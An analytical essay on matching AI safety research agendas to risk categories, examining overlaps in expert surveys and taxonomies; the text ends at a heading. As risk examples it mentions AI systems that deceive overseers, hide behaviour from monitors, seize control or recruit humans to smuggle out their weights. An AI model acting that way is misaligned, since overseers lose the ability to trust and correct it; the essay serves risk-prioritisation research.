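# Mapping AI safety research agendas onto risk scenarios when one agenda serves several risks

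## What it means to map research onto risks

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It ranges from studying a model's internal workings to testing whether the model could help someone build a weapon, and it responds to many dangers. Mapping research onto risks means working out which lines of research bear on which dangers, and how strongly.

Most people who want such a mapping want to know whether research effort matches the size of the risks. In *Mapping AI safety orgs to threat models*, a post on the EA Forum (the discussion site of the effective altruism movement), a user asked whether anyone had systematically matched the many new safety organisations to the ways AI could go wrong. The user hoped to see which risks were well covered and where gaps remained, so that funders could act on it, and suggested combining an existing catalogue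 of AI risks with an existing directory of organisations. The two lists would supply the headings of a table, but somebody would still have to judge which risks each organisation's work affects.

Answering the poster's question requires a measure of research, such as a count of papers, people or money, and a measure of risk, which in practice mostly means asking experts how likely or how bad various outcomes are. It also requires a mapping between the two, because they come under different headings and can't be compared without one. Suppose that 40 of every 100 safety papers concern interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and that experts consider deliberate misuse the largest risk. Those two facts don't show whether misuse gets too little attention. If interpretability does nothing against misuse, none of the 40 papers count as work on it. If half of them help, misuse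 has 20 papers that a quick look at the titles would have missed.

### Agendas, scenarios and categories

A *research agenda* is a line of work with shared methods or aims, such as interpretability, usually spread over many papers and organisations. Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal workings to try to explain how it arrives at its outputs. Evaluations are tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Robustness research aims to keep a system behaving as intended when its inputs are unfamiliar or someone is trying to break it.

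A *risk scenario*, which many researchers call a *threat model*, is a description of how AI could lead to serious harm. *Solving the Right Problem*, a review of the literature on existential risk by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, requires a threat model to describe causal mechanisms and pathways. By that standard, "AI causes human extinction" is not a threat model unless it comes with an account of how the extinction happens. The review also warns that research teams may be working from different threat models, or from ones they have never examined, which is a reason not to rely entirely on researchers' own statements about the purpose of their work.

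A *risk category* is looser than a scenario. It is a heading in a survey or taxonomy that covers several scenarios. Misuse, for example, is a category that includes the scenario of a hacker getting an AI system's help to attack a power grid. Research acts on scenarios. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens interrupts one particular chain of events, and it reduces misuse only because that chain is a form of misuse.

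A *mapping* is a table with agendas as rows and risks as columns. Each cell shows whether the work affects the risk, how much, and in which direction. The direction matters because safety research can increase a risk, even though nobody intends it to. For example, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how Google DeepMind plans to make very capable systems safe, recommends monitoring a system for bad behaviour. It also warns that training the system on the monitor's verdicts may teach it to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it.

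Partial mappings already exist. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists problems in AI alignment (roughly, getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and counts the agendas that could address each. It counts 24 for the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify, and 6 for the problem that a goal-directed system has reason to resist shutdown or modification. These problems are obstacles to building safe systems, so a reader still has to work out what harm each could lead to. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classified individual papers instead. They collected 1,780 works on AI safety and gave each up to three detailed categories from a taxonomy of risks and mitigation strategies. Using several categories allows for the fact that a paper may serve several risks, but it doesn't specify how much of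 the paper to credit to each.

### Why research lists and risk lists differ

Mapping research onto risks is not easy, because people who list research and people who list risks use different headings, for decent reasons.

People who list research tend to sort it by what researchers do. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, uses eight headings: alignment, security, robustness and reliability, interpretability and transparency, formal methods, evaluation and deployment, model governance, and socio-technical factors. The postdoc said that these follow research areas rather than threat models, and that some of them overlap. A reader replied with a spreadsheet that added columns beside the topics, including whether academic work on the topic helps reduce catastrophic risks and what its theory of change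 is (how the work is supposed to lead to the result). Those columns amount to a mapping, and the reader hoped others would help fill them in.

The categories in the postdoc's list are mixed too. Alignment includes both techniques, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge them better, and failures, such as deceptive alignment, in which a system pretends to share its developer's aims. Defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) come under security, and tests for dangerous capabilities come under evaluation, though both matter for misuse. Someone who matches research to risks by name alone will pair "alignment" research with "misalignment" risk and miss many of the other connections.

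Other research lists follow the stages of an AI system's life. They start with risk assessment, then cover methods for building a system that behaves as specified, monitoring and intervention once people are using it, and finally ways to prepare society for failures that the earlier stages don't prevent. Work on reducing the risk of biological weapons falls under all of these stages. Researchers can measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker, keep dangerous material out of its training data, watch for suspicious requests, or improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

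Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, ran into the same difficulty with mitigations, meaning actions that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk. They extracted 831 mitigations from 13 published frameworks and tried sorting them in several ways, including by the risk each one addresses. They could place the largest share by combining two other principles, the stage in the system's life and whether the action targets the technical system or human behaviour. Starting from that combination, they arrived at four categories with 23 subcategories, which hold 815 of the 831.

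Risk worked less well as a heading, probably in part because only seven of the 13 frameworks explicitly tied mitigations to risks. Two did so by implication, and four did not do so at all. Saeri and colleagues describe a mapping from mitigations to risks as "a critical next step". *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) cites their call for this mapping and extends the taxonomy with four categories and nine subcategories drawn from responses to real AI incidents.

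People who list risks, by contrast, want to describe how harm comes about, so they sort by cause, by who acts, or by the kind of harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviewed many of these lists and found little agreement on how to sort risks. Some authors sort by timing (before or after deployment) and by whether the cause lies inside or outside the system. Others sort by whether humans, AI systems or both act, or by who is accountable, with headings that range from diffuse responsibility to weaponisation by states. Chin calls the coverage and categorisation "fairly subjective". That seems right, although a subjective heading can still be useful if its author says what falls under it.

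Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions, including intent and whether the harm comes from an AI system succeeding or failing at something, and then attaches safety measures to the dimensions. Capability evaluations appear twice, once for harms from competent models and once for harms from humans, so describing the risks in more detail has not made the research more specific to any one of them.

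### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Shah and colleagues drew up their risk list with research in mind. They sort pathways to harm into four areas, grouping those that similar mitigations would address. Who has bad intent, if anyone, matters more for this grouping than whether the harm is a cyberattack or a pandemic.

| Risk area | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker uses the system to attack critical infrastructure |
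| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The system gives overseers a convincing answer that it knows to be wrong |
| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without knowing that it will | An agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm | Humanity gradually loses control as AI systems take over political and economic responsibilities |

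The first two rows show the logic most clearly. A developer can vet users to keep malicious ones away from a dangerous capability. An AI system with bad aims already has the capability, so the developer must train it to have better aims, or treat it as an untrusted insider and limit what it can access. Mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering such as testing helps a lot.

Grouping risks by remedy makes it somewhat easier to map research onto them, but the fourth area, structural risks, fits this principle badly. Shah and colleagues say that structural risks often need their own individual approaches, so the group is defined largely by the lack of a common remedy. They leave both structural risks and mistakes out of the scope of their plan, but note that much of the technical work on misuse and misalignment will also be relevant to structural risks.

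The definition of misalignment uses the word "knowingly" to exclude mistakes, but in a very broad sense. A system "knows" whatever is in principle present in the model or its training, even if it could never put it into words. A loan-approval system that marks down applicants from minority groups therefore counts as misaligned, as does a chatbot that flatters its users. A count of "misalignment" papers under this definition thus measures something different from a survey question about AI takeover. Loss of control belongs under misalignment when a system actively evades its overseers, and under structural risks when people slowly hand over decisions without intending to.

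Shah and colleagues describe the four areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and expect many concrete scenarios to be mixtures. In their example, a misaligned AI system recruits a malicious human to help it smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so both the system and the human are acting against the developer.

The overlap between misuse and misalignment causes little trouble for someone choosing safeguards. The paper recommends starting with the measures from both areas and looking later for any that are specific to the combination. The overlap causes more trouble for someone adding up risks. One expert may classify the scenario as misuse, another as misalignment, and a third as both, so the size of each category depends partly on how experts classify scenarios.

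### A small grid

The grid below maps three agendas onto three of these risks. Most entries follow Shah and colleagues, who class interpretability as an "enabler", meaning research that strengthens other defences.

| | Misuse | Misalignment | Structural risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability** | Monitors that read a model's internal activity can flag harmful requests | Researchers may catch a system that only appears to share its developer's aims | |
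| **Evaluations** | Tests reveal whether a model has capabilities that an attacker could use | Tests reveal whether a model could do severe harm if it tried | Field studies can pick up slow effects on work or public debate |
| **Robustness** | Safeguards hold up against users who try to get round them | Training on difficult cases keeps behaviour good in new situations | Regulators can hold models to loosely worded standards if training makes models meet them reliably |

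Eight of the nine cells have an entry, and a determined reader could probably find one for the ninth. Simply ticking each cell would hide how unequal the entries are. Testing for dangerous capabilities is close to the centre of any plan against misuse, whereas robustness research helps with structural risks only if regulators use it, which they may not.

The grid has two faults. One is that rows have entries in several columns. Three agendas have produced eight entries, so counting entries makes the amount of research look nearly three times as large as it is. Research that bears on two or more risks in the list is *shared work*, and research that bears on only one is *dedicated work*. Other things being equal, a test that helps against two risks is worth more than a test that helps against one. The problem is how to credit shared work, which an explicit counting rule would solve.

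The other fault is that the columns overlap. The scenario of an AI system with a human accomplice belongs in two of them, regardless of what research addresses it. The fix is to redraw the list of risks, or at least to state which scenarios appear in it twice.

Fixing one fault doesn't fix the other. Even if the columns didn't overlap, evaluations would still belong in all three. And if every paper served only one column, a scenario that sits in two columns would still inflate the total risk. But the faults do affect each other, because what counts as shared work depends on how the columns are drawn. If misuse and misalignment were merged into one column, interpretability, which this grid lists under both, would become dedicated work even though the research hadn't changed.

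That dependence determines the order in which to build a mapping. The first step is to list the risks. The second is to describe how research could affect each risk, such as what a result in interpretability would change and for whom. The third is to decide what to include as research and label it. A counting rule then turns the labels into amounts of research. It can assign a shared paper to one risk, count it in full for every risk it serves, or divide it among them. Asking experts directly which research areas deserve more resources can replace some of this work, but the answers then rely on the experts' own unstated mappings. The last step is the comparison the EA Forum poster wanted, between the amounts of research and a *benchmark*, the set of expert judgments about how large each risk is.

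## Where the risk categories used in expert surveys overlap

An expert survey is a clear benchmark only if its risk categories are clear. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent benchmark, with 272 experts and 24 risk categories. In a smaller survey from 2020, 75 researchers judged the likelihood of five scenarios of existential catastrophe. Both teams have acknowledged that some of their categories overlap.

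### The 2026 Delphi study

A Delphi study surveys experts in several rounds. Between rounds, the experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and may then change their own. Alexander Saeri, who also led the 2025 taxonomy of mitigations, and colleagues ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. The experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of work on AI risk or governance. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

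For each category, experts distributed 100 points across five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. An expert who gave a risk 5, 15, 40, 25 and 15 points, from negligible to catastrophic, put the chance of catastrophic harm at 15 percent and the expected severity at 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Each expert did this once for a world that carries on as usual and once for a world where companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective measures against AI risks.

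The experts rated only the fields they knew. As many as 163 rated lack of transparency, but only 34 rated environmental harm. Differences between the ratings of two risks may therefore partly reflect who rated them. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists may be especially worried about their own field.

These five categories had the highest expected severity if the world carries on as usual:

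| Risk category | What it covers | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI systems with abilities that raise their potential for mass harm, such as deception, weapons design or hacking | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4 |
| Competitive dynamics | A race between developers or states that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6 |
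| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI to develop weapons or malware, or to cause mass harm with weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5 |
| Power centralization | AI concentrating power and resources in the hands of a few | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8 |
| False information | AI systems inadvertently producing or spreading falsehoods | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1 |

The order within the table means little, since the top and bottom entries differ by only 0.05 points of severity. The percentages are averages of what the experts believe, and they are high across the list, with 18 of the 24 categories at 10 percent or more.

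These figures can't be added to get the joint probability, meaning the chance that at least one of the catastrophes happens. The five in the table add up to 89.9 percent, but the 18 categories add up to at least 180 percent, and a probability can't exceed 100 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that they did not assess the joint probability and that catastrophes are likely to be correlated, so separate catastrophes may tend to happen together. The categories may also overlap, in which case the same catastrophe would be counted under two headings.

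The weapons and cyberattacks category covers harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon, while the dangerous capabilities category covers harm that could come about through misuse, misalignment or accident. Saeri and colleagues concede in a footnote that the two overlap in practice, and that an AI system helping someone to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. An expert who mainly fears an engineered pandemic may therefore have given both categories a high chance of catastrophe because of the same pandemic. The published averages don't show how often this happened, so the chance of a catastrophe in at least one of the two categories could be anywhere from barely higher than the chance for a single category to close to the sum of both.

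Overlap distorts the study's other main question in a different way. That question let all 272 experts, whatever their field, pick up to three of the 24 risks as their top concerns for the next five years. The weapons and cyberattacks category came first, picked by 26.8 percent of experts, and 21.6 percent picked dangerous capabilities. Experts worried about AI-made weapons could have picked either category, or both for the same worry. The share of experts who picked at least one of the two could therefore be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly half.

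Some experts seem to have chosen several categories because of one worry. The same comment, about AI tools that make hacking and fraud easier for criminals, appears in the study's supplement under AI security vulnerabilities, under weapons and cyberattacks, and under fraud and scams. The expert wrote it to explain their choice of top concerns, so a single trend probably accounts for all three choices.

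Saeri and colleagues list as a limitation that their taxonomy "forced distinct labels" on some risks that overlap or interact, such as disinformation and the erosion of trust in institutions. In the supplement, they explain that they chose this taxonomy partly because its designers meant the categories to be mutually exclusive, so that experts would rate clearly distinct risks. This reason is hard to reconcile with their own footnote about bioweapons, and it contradicts the paper that introduced the taxonomy, which several of them also wrote.

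### How the MIT AI Risk Repository files a risk

The 24 categories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of AI risks. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched for published classifications of AI risk, copied out every risk they found, and sorted the results. By March 2025 the database contained 1,612 risks from 65 documents. A newer version of the paper (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

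The AI Risk Repository sorts risks in two ways, because lists of causes and lists of harms wouldn't fit into a single scheme. Its causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether they do so intentionally, and whether this happens before or after deployment. Its domain taxonomy groups risks by subject into seven domains, such as misinformation, which divide into the 24 subdomains that the Delphi panel rated.

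Slattery and colleagues used a different rule in each taxonomy for risks that fit more than one category. In the causal taxonomy, they put these risks under "Other", along with unclear cases. This keeps the remaining categories separate, but 31 percent of the risks have "Other" as their intent. The domain taxonomy has no "Other" category. A single reviewer placed each risk in the most relevant domain and discussed it with the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues describe the domains as "not mutually exclusive" and give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could go under either misinformation or malicious use.

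The single-category rule assigns each database entry to one category, so every entry counts once. The experts in the Delphi study instead saw a definition of each category and estimated how much harm would fall under it. None of the 24 definitions expressly excludes harm that belongs mainly under another category, so an expert on weapons had no reason to leave out harm from a bioweapon just because a colleague might count it under dangerous capabilities.

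The experts' comments suggest that some of them counted harm from one category when rating another. The false information category, for example, covers only falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently, but one expert's comment on its severity starts with scams, which the expert estimates cost Australia alone about $10 billion a year. Scams are deliberate and belong to a separate category, fraud and scams. Scam losses were also used to support a rating in that category, where an expert commented that losses from AI-enabled scams already exceed the threshold for catastrophe.

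The Repository's numbers can't replace expert judgment either, because they measure how often authors mention a risk rather than how large it is. Competitive dynamics makes up only 1 percent of the entries, although the Delphi panel rated it among the most severe risks on the list.

One way to test a list of risk categories for overlap is to compare their wording. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a taxonomy of risks from AI agents in workplaces, calculates the similarity of every pair of its 15 categories on a scale from 0 to 1. The average is 0.01 for vocabulary and 0.24 for meaning, which the paper takes as a sign of little overlap. These scores show that the descriptions are distinct, but they are weaker evidence that the events are. For example, descriptions of an arms race and of a deceptive AI system have few words in common, but an arms race may well lead to a deceptive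 system. An average over 105 pairs can also hide a few pairs that overlap heavily. A slower but better test is to take concrete scenarios and count how many categories each one fits.

### Five scenarios from 2020

The older survey dealt only with the worst outcomes, those in which humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. The researchers were to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and then to say how probable it was that each of these scenarios had been the cause:

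- **Superintelligence.** A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of taking over the world. The name comes from a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.
- **Influence-seeking systems.** Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all influence over the future. This is part 2 of "What failure looks like", a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.
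- **Easy-to-measure goals.** AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence. This is part 1 of the same essay.
- **War.** Humans destroy their own future in a war that developments in AI have made worse, using AI-enabled, nuclear or other weapons.
- **Misuse.** One or more people or groups deliberately misuse AI and so cause the catastrophe.

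The survey also had a box for "other scenarios". The probabilities are conditional on a catastrophe, so they don't measure how likely one is. Two researchers could give identical answers even if one considers a catastrophe almost certain and the other considers it very unlikely. These percentages are therefore not comparable with those of the Delphi study.

Clarke and colleagues tried to keep the scenarios apart with exclusion clauses. The scenario about easy-to-measure goals excluded any case in which one of the other two takeover scenarios also occurred. The misuse scenario excluded misuse in a war that would not have happened without developments in AI. Such clauses give one category priority over another, so the figure for misuse covers only misuse outside such wars. But the clauses covered only some of the boundaries. If a state at war hands its weapons to AI systems and the systems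 then seize control, the catastrophe could count as war or as takeover. If somebody deliberately builds a hostile superintelligence, it could count as misuse or as the first scenario on the list.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the survey team told a critic that they knew of several limitations, especially about whether the scenarios were mutually exclusive. The critic had also found a problem with the survey's overall scope, which covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Read literally, that includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI system would have prevented if someone had built it. The team had intended to include such cases but had not made this clear, and one respondent remembered being unsure what to do about them.

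The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 percent. Individual researchers disagreed a great deal. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70 percent or more, while 64 percent of the researchers gave 10 percent or less to at least three of the options. Their confidence was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

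#### Why the medians don't add up

Three of the five scenarios involve misaligned AI systems taking control: superintelligence, influence-seeking systems and easy-to-measure goals. The median for each is at most 12.5 percent, so the three medians add up to at most 37.5 percent. But when Clarke and colleagues added up each researcher's answers for the three scenarios, the median total was 50 percent.

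Both figures can be right. Imagine three researchers who all think that takeover accounts for half of the danger but disagree about the form it would take:

| | Superintelligence | Influence-seeking systems | Easy-to-measure goals | Takeover in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 40% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Researcher B | 5% | 40% | 5% | 50% |
| Researcher C | 5% | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| **Median** | 5% | 5% | 5% | **50%** |
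| **Mean** | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | **50%** |

The three medians add up to 15 percent, although every researcher put the total at 50. A median ignores how far the highest answer lies above the middle one, and here only one researcher gives each scenario a high probability. Means reflect the size of every answer, so they add up to the total if everyone answers every question. In the actual survey, the means for the five scenarios were between 15 and 18 percent. Three of them add up to between 45 and 54 percent, close to the median total of 50. The match need not be exact, because Clarke and colleagues had told researchers to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

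The medians in the imaginary example add up to too little even though the scenarios don't overlap. Overlap instead inflates the total, so a survey with both problems could produce a sensible-looking total by luck. Anyone who wants a figure for a group of scenarios needs each respondent's answers, or a survey that asks about the group directly.

### Four ways for categories to overlap

In the Delphi list, the category for AI systems that perform worse for some groups than for others falls almost entirely within the category for unfair discrimination. One expert gave the example of a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. That is unequal performance, and it is also discrimination under the study's definition, which covers any unequal treatment of groups that leads to unfair outcomes.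 The same overlap occurs when someone combines two lists and puts a general heading such as "misuse" next to "weapons and cyberattacks", which is one of its subdomains in the Repository.

**Some risk categories can cause others.** If a company skips safety tests to beat a rival and releases a system that pursues its own goals with disastrous results, the disaster belongs under both competitive dynamics and misalignment. Several members of the Delphi panel noticed such links. One described competitive dynamics as "upstream" of many other risks, and another saw multi-agent risks, which arise when many AI systems interact, more as a catalyst for other risks than as a risk in their own right.

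The experts handled these links in different ways. One counted later harms under their cause, giving governance failure a 40 percent chance of catastrophic harm because it leads to racing and unsafe deployment. Another counted later harms only under the outcomes, giving lack of transparency a low rating because other categories on the list already capture the harm it leads to. If raters of a single category differ in the same way, their average mixes estimates of two different quantities and is not a meaningful estimate of either.

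Slattery and colleagues built two taxonomies to try to separate causes from harms. But the causal taxonomy covers only who acted, with what intent and when. Weak regulation and races between companies don't fit there, so they are in the domain taxonomy, alongside the harms they help cause.

An AI system that could design a pathogen harms nobody until a person or a system uses that ability. The definition of dangerous capabilities lists malicious people, misaligned systems and system failures as the routes to mass harm, so every catastrophe in the category is also a catastrophe of another kind. Experts asked to rate a capability can end up considering its use instead. One who rated dangerous capabilities cited casualties from AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, which belong under weapons by the study's own distinction.

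One event can cause harms that belong to different risk categories. In 2022 a cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross exposed the personal data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people and disrupted the organisation's work. An expert on the Delphi panel cited it to show how badly such attacks can hurt charities. A similar attack carried out with the help of AI would fall under loss of privacy as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Neither category contains the other, since many attacks expose no personal data and many leaks involve no attack. The study's severity scale makes double counting easy because it defines each level separately for ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss and privacy. An event that is severe enough in one area can raise the rating of every category it falls under.

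Some pairs of categories overlap in more than one way. The Delphi study's definition of power centralization includes an increase in social inequality, and "inequality and unemployment" is another category on the list. One could see the concentration of power as the cause of the inequality, or see both as results of the same economic change. People who sort overlaps will disagree about cases like this one, so they should write down which reading they chose.

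### The case for lists that overlap

A list with overlapping categories can still be good, depending on its purpose. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the Repository offers an accessible overview of threats, a common frame of reference and an easy way to find relevant risks. Overlap helps with these purposes because users may look for the same risk under different categories. Someone at a defence ministry may start from weapons and an engineer at an AI company from dangerous capabilities, and both should find bioweapons. Under the single-category rule, a user who filters the database for dangerous capabilities will miss any bioweapon entry that a reviewer filed under weapons, so for searching it would be better to give an entry several labels.

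Separate headings also make neglected subjects visible. The average document in the Repository mentions only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and only 21 percent mention competitive dynamics. If Slattery and colleagues had counted racing under the accidents it might cause, their results would not show the 21 percent figure.

Risk lists should also include causes because people can act on them. The Delphi panel estimated that pragmatic measures would reduce the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics from 16.6 to about 7 percent. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public presentation of the study, gives competitive dynamics as an example of a risk that may need international coordination. If a list included only final harms, governments would have no category under which to discuss such competition.

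Saeri and colleagues accepted broad categories in their Delphi study because finer ones would have been too much work for the experts. The panel already had to judge 24 risks under two sets of assumptions and rate who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for it.

These are good reasons to keep overlapping lists, as long as readers take each category by itself. "How bad could a race between AI companies get?" is a sensible question whatever else is on the list. The overlap becomes a problem when someone treats the answers as shares of a total, as Maxime Riche did with the 2020 survey. Riche linked each scenario to a field of research that would make it less likely, and concluded that, on importance alone, work on cooperation would be only half as valuable as work on the hard version of AI alignment. Sam Clarke, who co-wrote the survey, doubted that the results could support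 this. Clarke replied that the respondents had been very uncertain, that the scenarios overlapped, and that there was "no 1-1 mapping" between fields and scenarios, since better cooperation might make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely.

Riche answered that the three takeover scenarios did not seem to overlap much with war and misuse. This is reasonable, since most of the confusion in the 2020 list is probably among the takeover scenarios themselves, and that does not affect a comparison of takeover as a whole with the other scenarios. Riche accepted Clarke's last objection and agreed that the calculation needed a more precise model of which research affects which scenario.

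## Turning overlapping risk categories into a usable list

Most people who want to compare research with expert opinion can't afford to run a new survey, so they have to use the categories from an existing one. They can draw up a second list with less overlap and translate the survey's categories into it. This takes five steps: separate causes from harms, describe each scenario by a few attributes, write down the translation, leave room for what doesn't fit, and test the list on real events.

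### Step one: separate causes from harms

Chin splits each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin treats the capabilities as a hazard and not yet a harm because the same model could also help with medical research.

The five leading categories in the Delphi study fall at different points along this chain. Competitive dynamics comes before the hazard, dangerous capabilities are the hazard, weapons and cyberattacks are mostly events, and power centralization is a consequence. False information is hard to place because its definition covers both the spread of falsehoods and the harm to people who act on them.

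A usable list defines all its risks at one level, and the best level for matching research to risks is the event. Consequences are too broad, because mass death could follow from a pandemic, a war or an AI takeover, and work that prevents one may do nothing about the others. Causes are too remote, since a race between companies could end in almost any disaster on the list. People can still act on causes, so each scenario should include a note of the conditions that make it more likely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a similar layout. It treats race dynamics as an amplifier of other risks and groups dangerous capabilities separately from misuse, misalignment and systemic risks.

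Some risks have no clear event. Chin found none for environmental harm, which builds up continuously, and thought almost anything might trigger a geopolitical conflict. For risks like these, the list has to include a process instead, such as "data centres burn more fossil fuel every year".

### Step two: describe each scenario by its attributes

A scenario that mixes misuse with misalignment is hard to classify only if each scenario must go under one or the other. Describing scenarios by their attributes removes this problem, because a mixed case just has a different combination of values.

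Chin's seven dimensions are a published model for this. They are intent, competency (whether the AI system succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful), entity (human, AI or both), polarity (one agent or several), linearity (a direct chain or feedback loops), reach (whether the harm spills over to outsiders) and order (a direct effect or a knock-on effect). That is more than most mappings of research need. Four questions probably do most of the work:

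| Scenario | Who intends harm? | What fails? | One actor or many? | Sudden or gradual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist group uses a model to make a pathogen | People | Safeguards around the system | One | Sudden |
| An AI system evades its overseers and seizes control | The AI system | The system's aims | One | Sudden |
| A misaligned system recruits a malicious human | Both | Safeguards and aims | One | Sudden |
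| An agent overloads a power grid by mistake | Nobody | The system's competence | One | Sudden |
| Automated weapons on two sides turn a border incident into a war | Nobody | Institutions | Many | Sudden |
| People hand over decisions until they can't take them back | Nobody | Institutions | Many | Gradual |

Each question needs a definition. "One actor" here includes a group that acts together, so the AI system and its accomplice count as one. "Sudden or gradual" is harder to define. Chin compares gradual loss of control to the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered in less than half an hour. Trading algorithms drove the crash, but the market's shift to algorithmic trading had taken years. Whether a coder calls this sudden or gradual depends on whether they time the crash or the shift. The table uses the length of the shift, because that is when people could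 still have changed course.

Chin's own coding shows how easily risks can still overlap under such a scheme. In the table summarising six risks, nine of the 42 entries are "variable". Cyber offence, for example, has "variable" under entity because the attacker could be a person or an AI system acting alone. That is accurate, but it combines misuse and misalignment in one row, which a list for mapping research should split. The coding of gradual loss of control is also inconsistent. The text leaves its competency and order open, while the summary table gives them as "competent" and "first-order".

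Attributes also help find scenarios that nobody has thought to include. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) studied what governments would need to be able to do in an AI emergency. They chose four classes of threat (power concentration, loss of control, biological attack and cyberattack) and three yes-or-no attributes, such as whether anyone intended the harm. Three such attributes have eight combinations, so they looked for eight scenarios in each class. They did this to avoid the imbalance of an American list of 15 emergency-planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism.

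In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues counted how many government capabilities were indispensable in each scenario. The count varied about as much within a class as between classes, which suggests that attributes are at least as informative for a planner as a label like "cyber". The evidence is thin, because the team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The method is also designed for variety and doesn't account for likelihood, so the number of scenarios in a class doesn't measure the size of the risk.

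### Step three: write a crosswalk

The crosswalk below is a table that translates the five leading Delphi categories into Google DeepMind's four risk areas. The attributes give a simple rule for most cases: harm that people intend is misuse, harm that an AI system intends is misalignment, and harm that nobody intends is a mistake if one actor causes it and a structural risk if many do.

Research shares add up to 100 percent, so people who compare them with risks tend to scale the risks to 100 as well. The points in the table are each category's chance of catastrophe as a percentage of the sum of all five, 89.9. For dangerous capabilities, that is 21.5 ÷ 89.9, or 23.9 points.

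| Delphi category | Points | Goes to | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 23.9 | Misuse or misalignment | The definition names malicious people, misaligned systems and system failures |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 23.4 | Misuse | Little, since the category requires a person to use AI |
| Power centralization | 20.0 | Structural risks | A deliberate seizure of power would be misuse |
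| Competitive dynamics | 18.5 | Structural risks | It is a cause, and step one would move it to the notes |
| False information | 14.2 | Mistakes | A system that knowingly misleads people would be misaligned |

Doubtful categories need a rule, and the person who writes the crosswalk should fix it before looking at any figures for research. The single-category rule that Slattery and colleagues used is quick but hides the doubt. Another rule divides a category equally among the routes that its definition names. That looks fair, but nothing in the experts' answers supports equal parts. The safest rule is to work out the result for each defensible choice and report them all:

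| | Dangerous capabilities go to misuse | They go to misalignment | They divide equally among three routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | 47.3 | 23.4 | 31.3 |
| **Misalignment** | 0 | 23.9 | 8.0 |
| **Structural risks** | 38.5 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| **Mistakes** | 14.2 | 14.2 | 22.2 |

Two coders can read the same expert answers correctly and still put misalignment at either zero or about a quarter of the total. If 20 percent of safety papers dealt with misalignment, the first coder would conclude that the field devotes far too much attention to it, and the second that it devotes slightly too little.

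#### Why the points are doubtful

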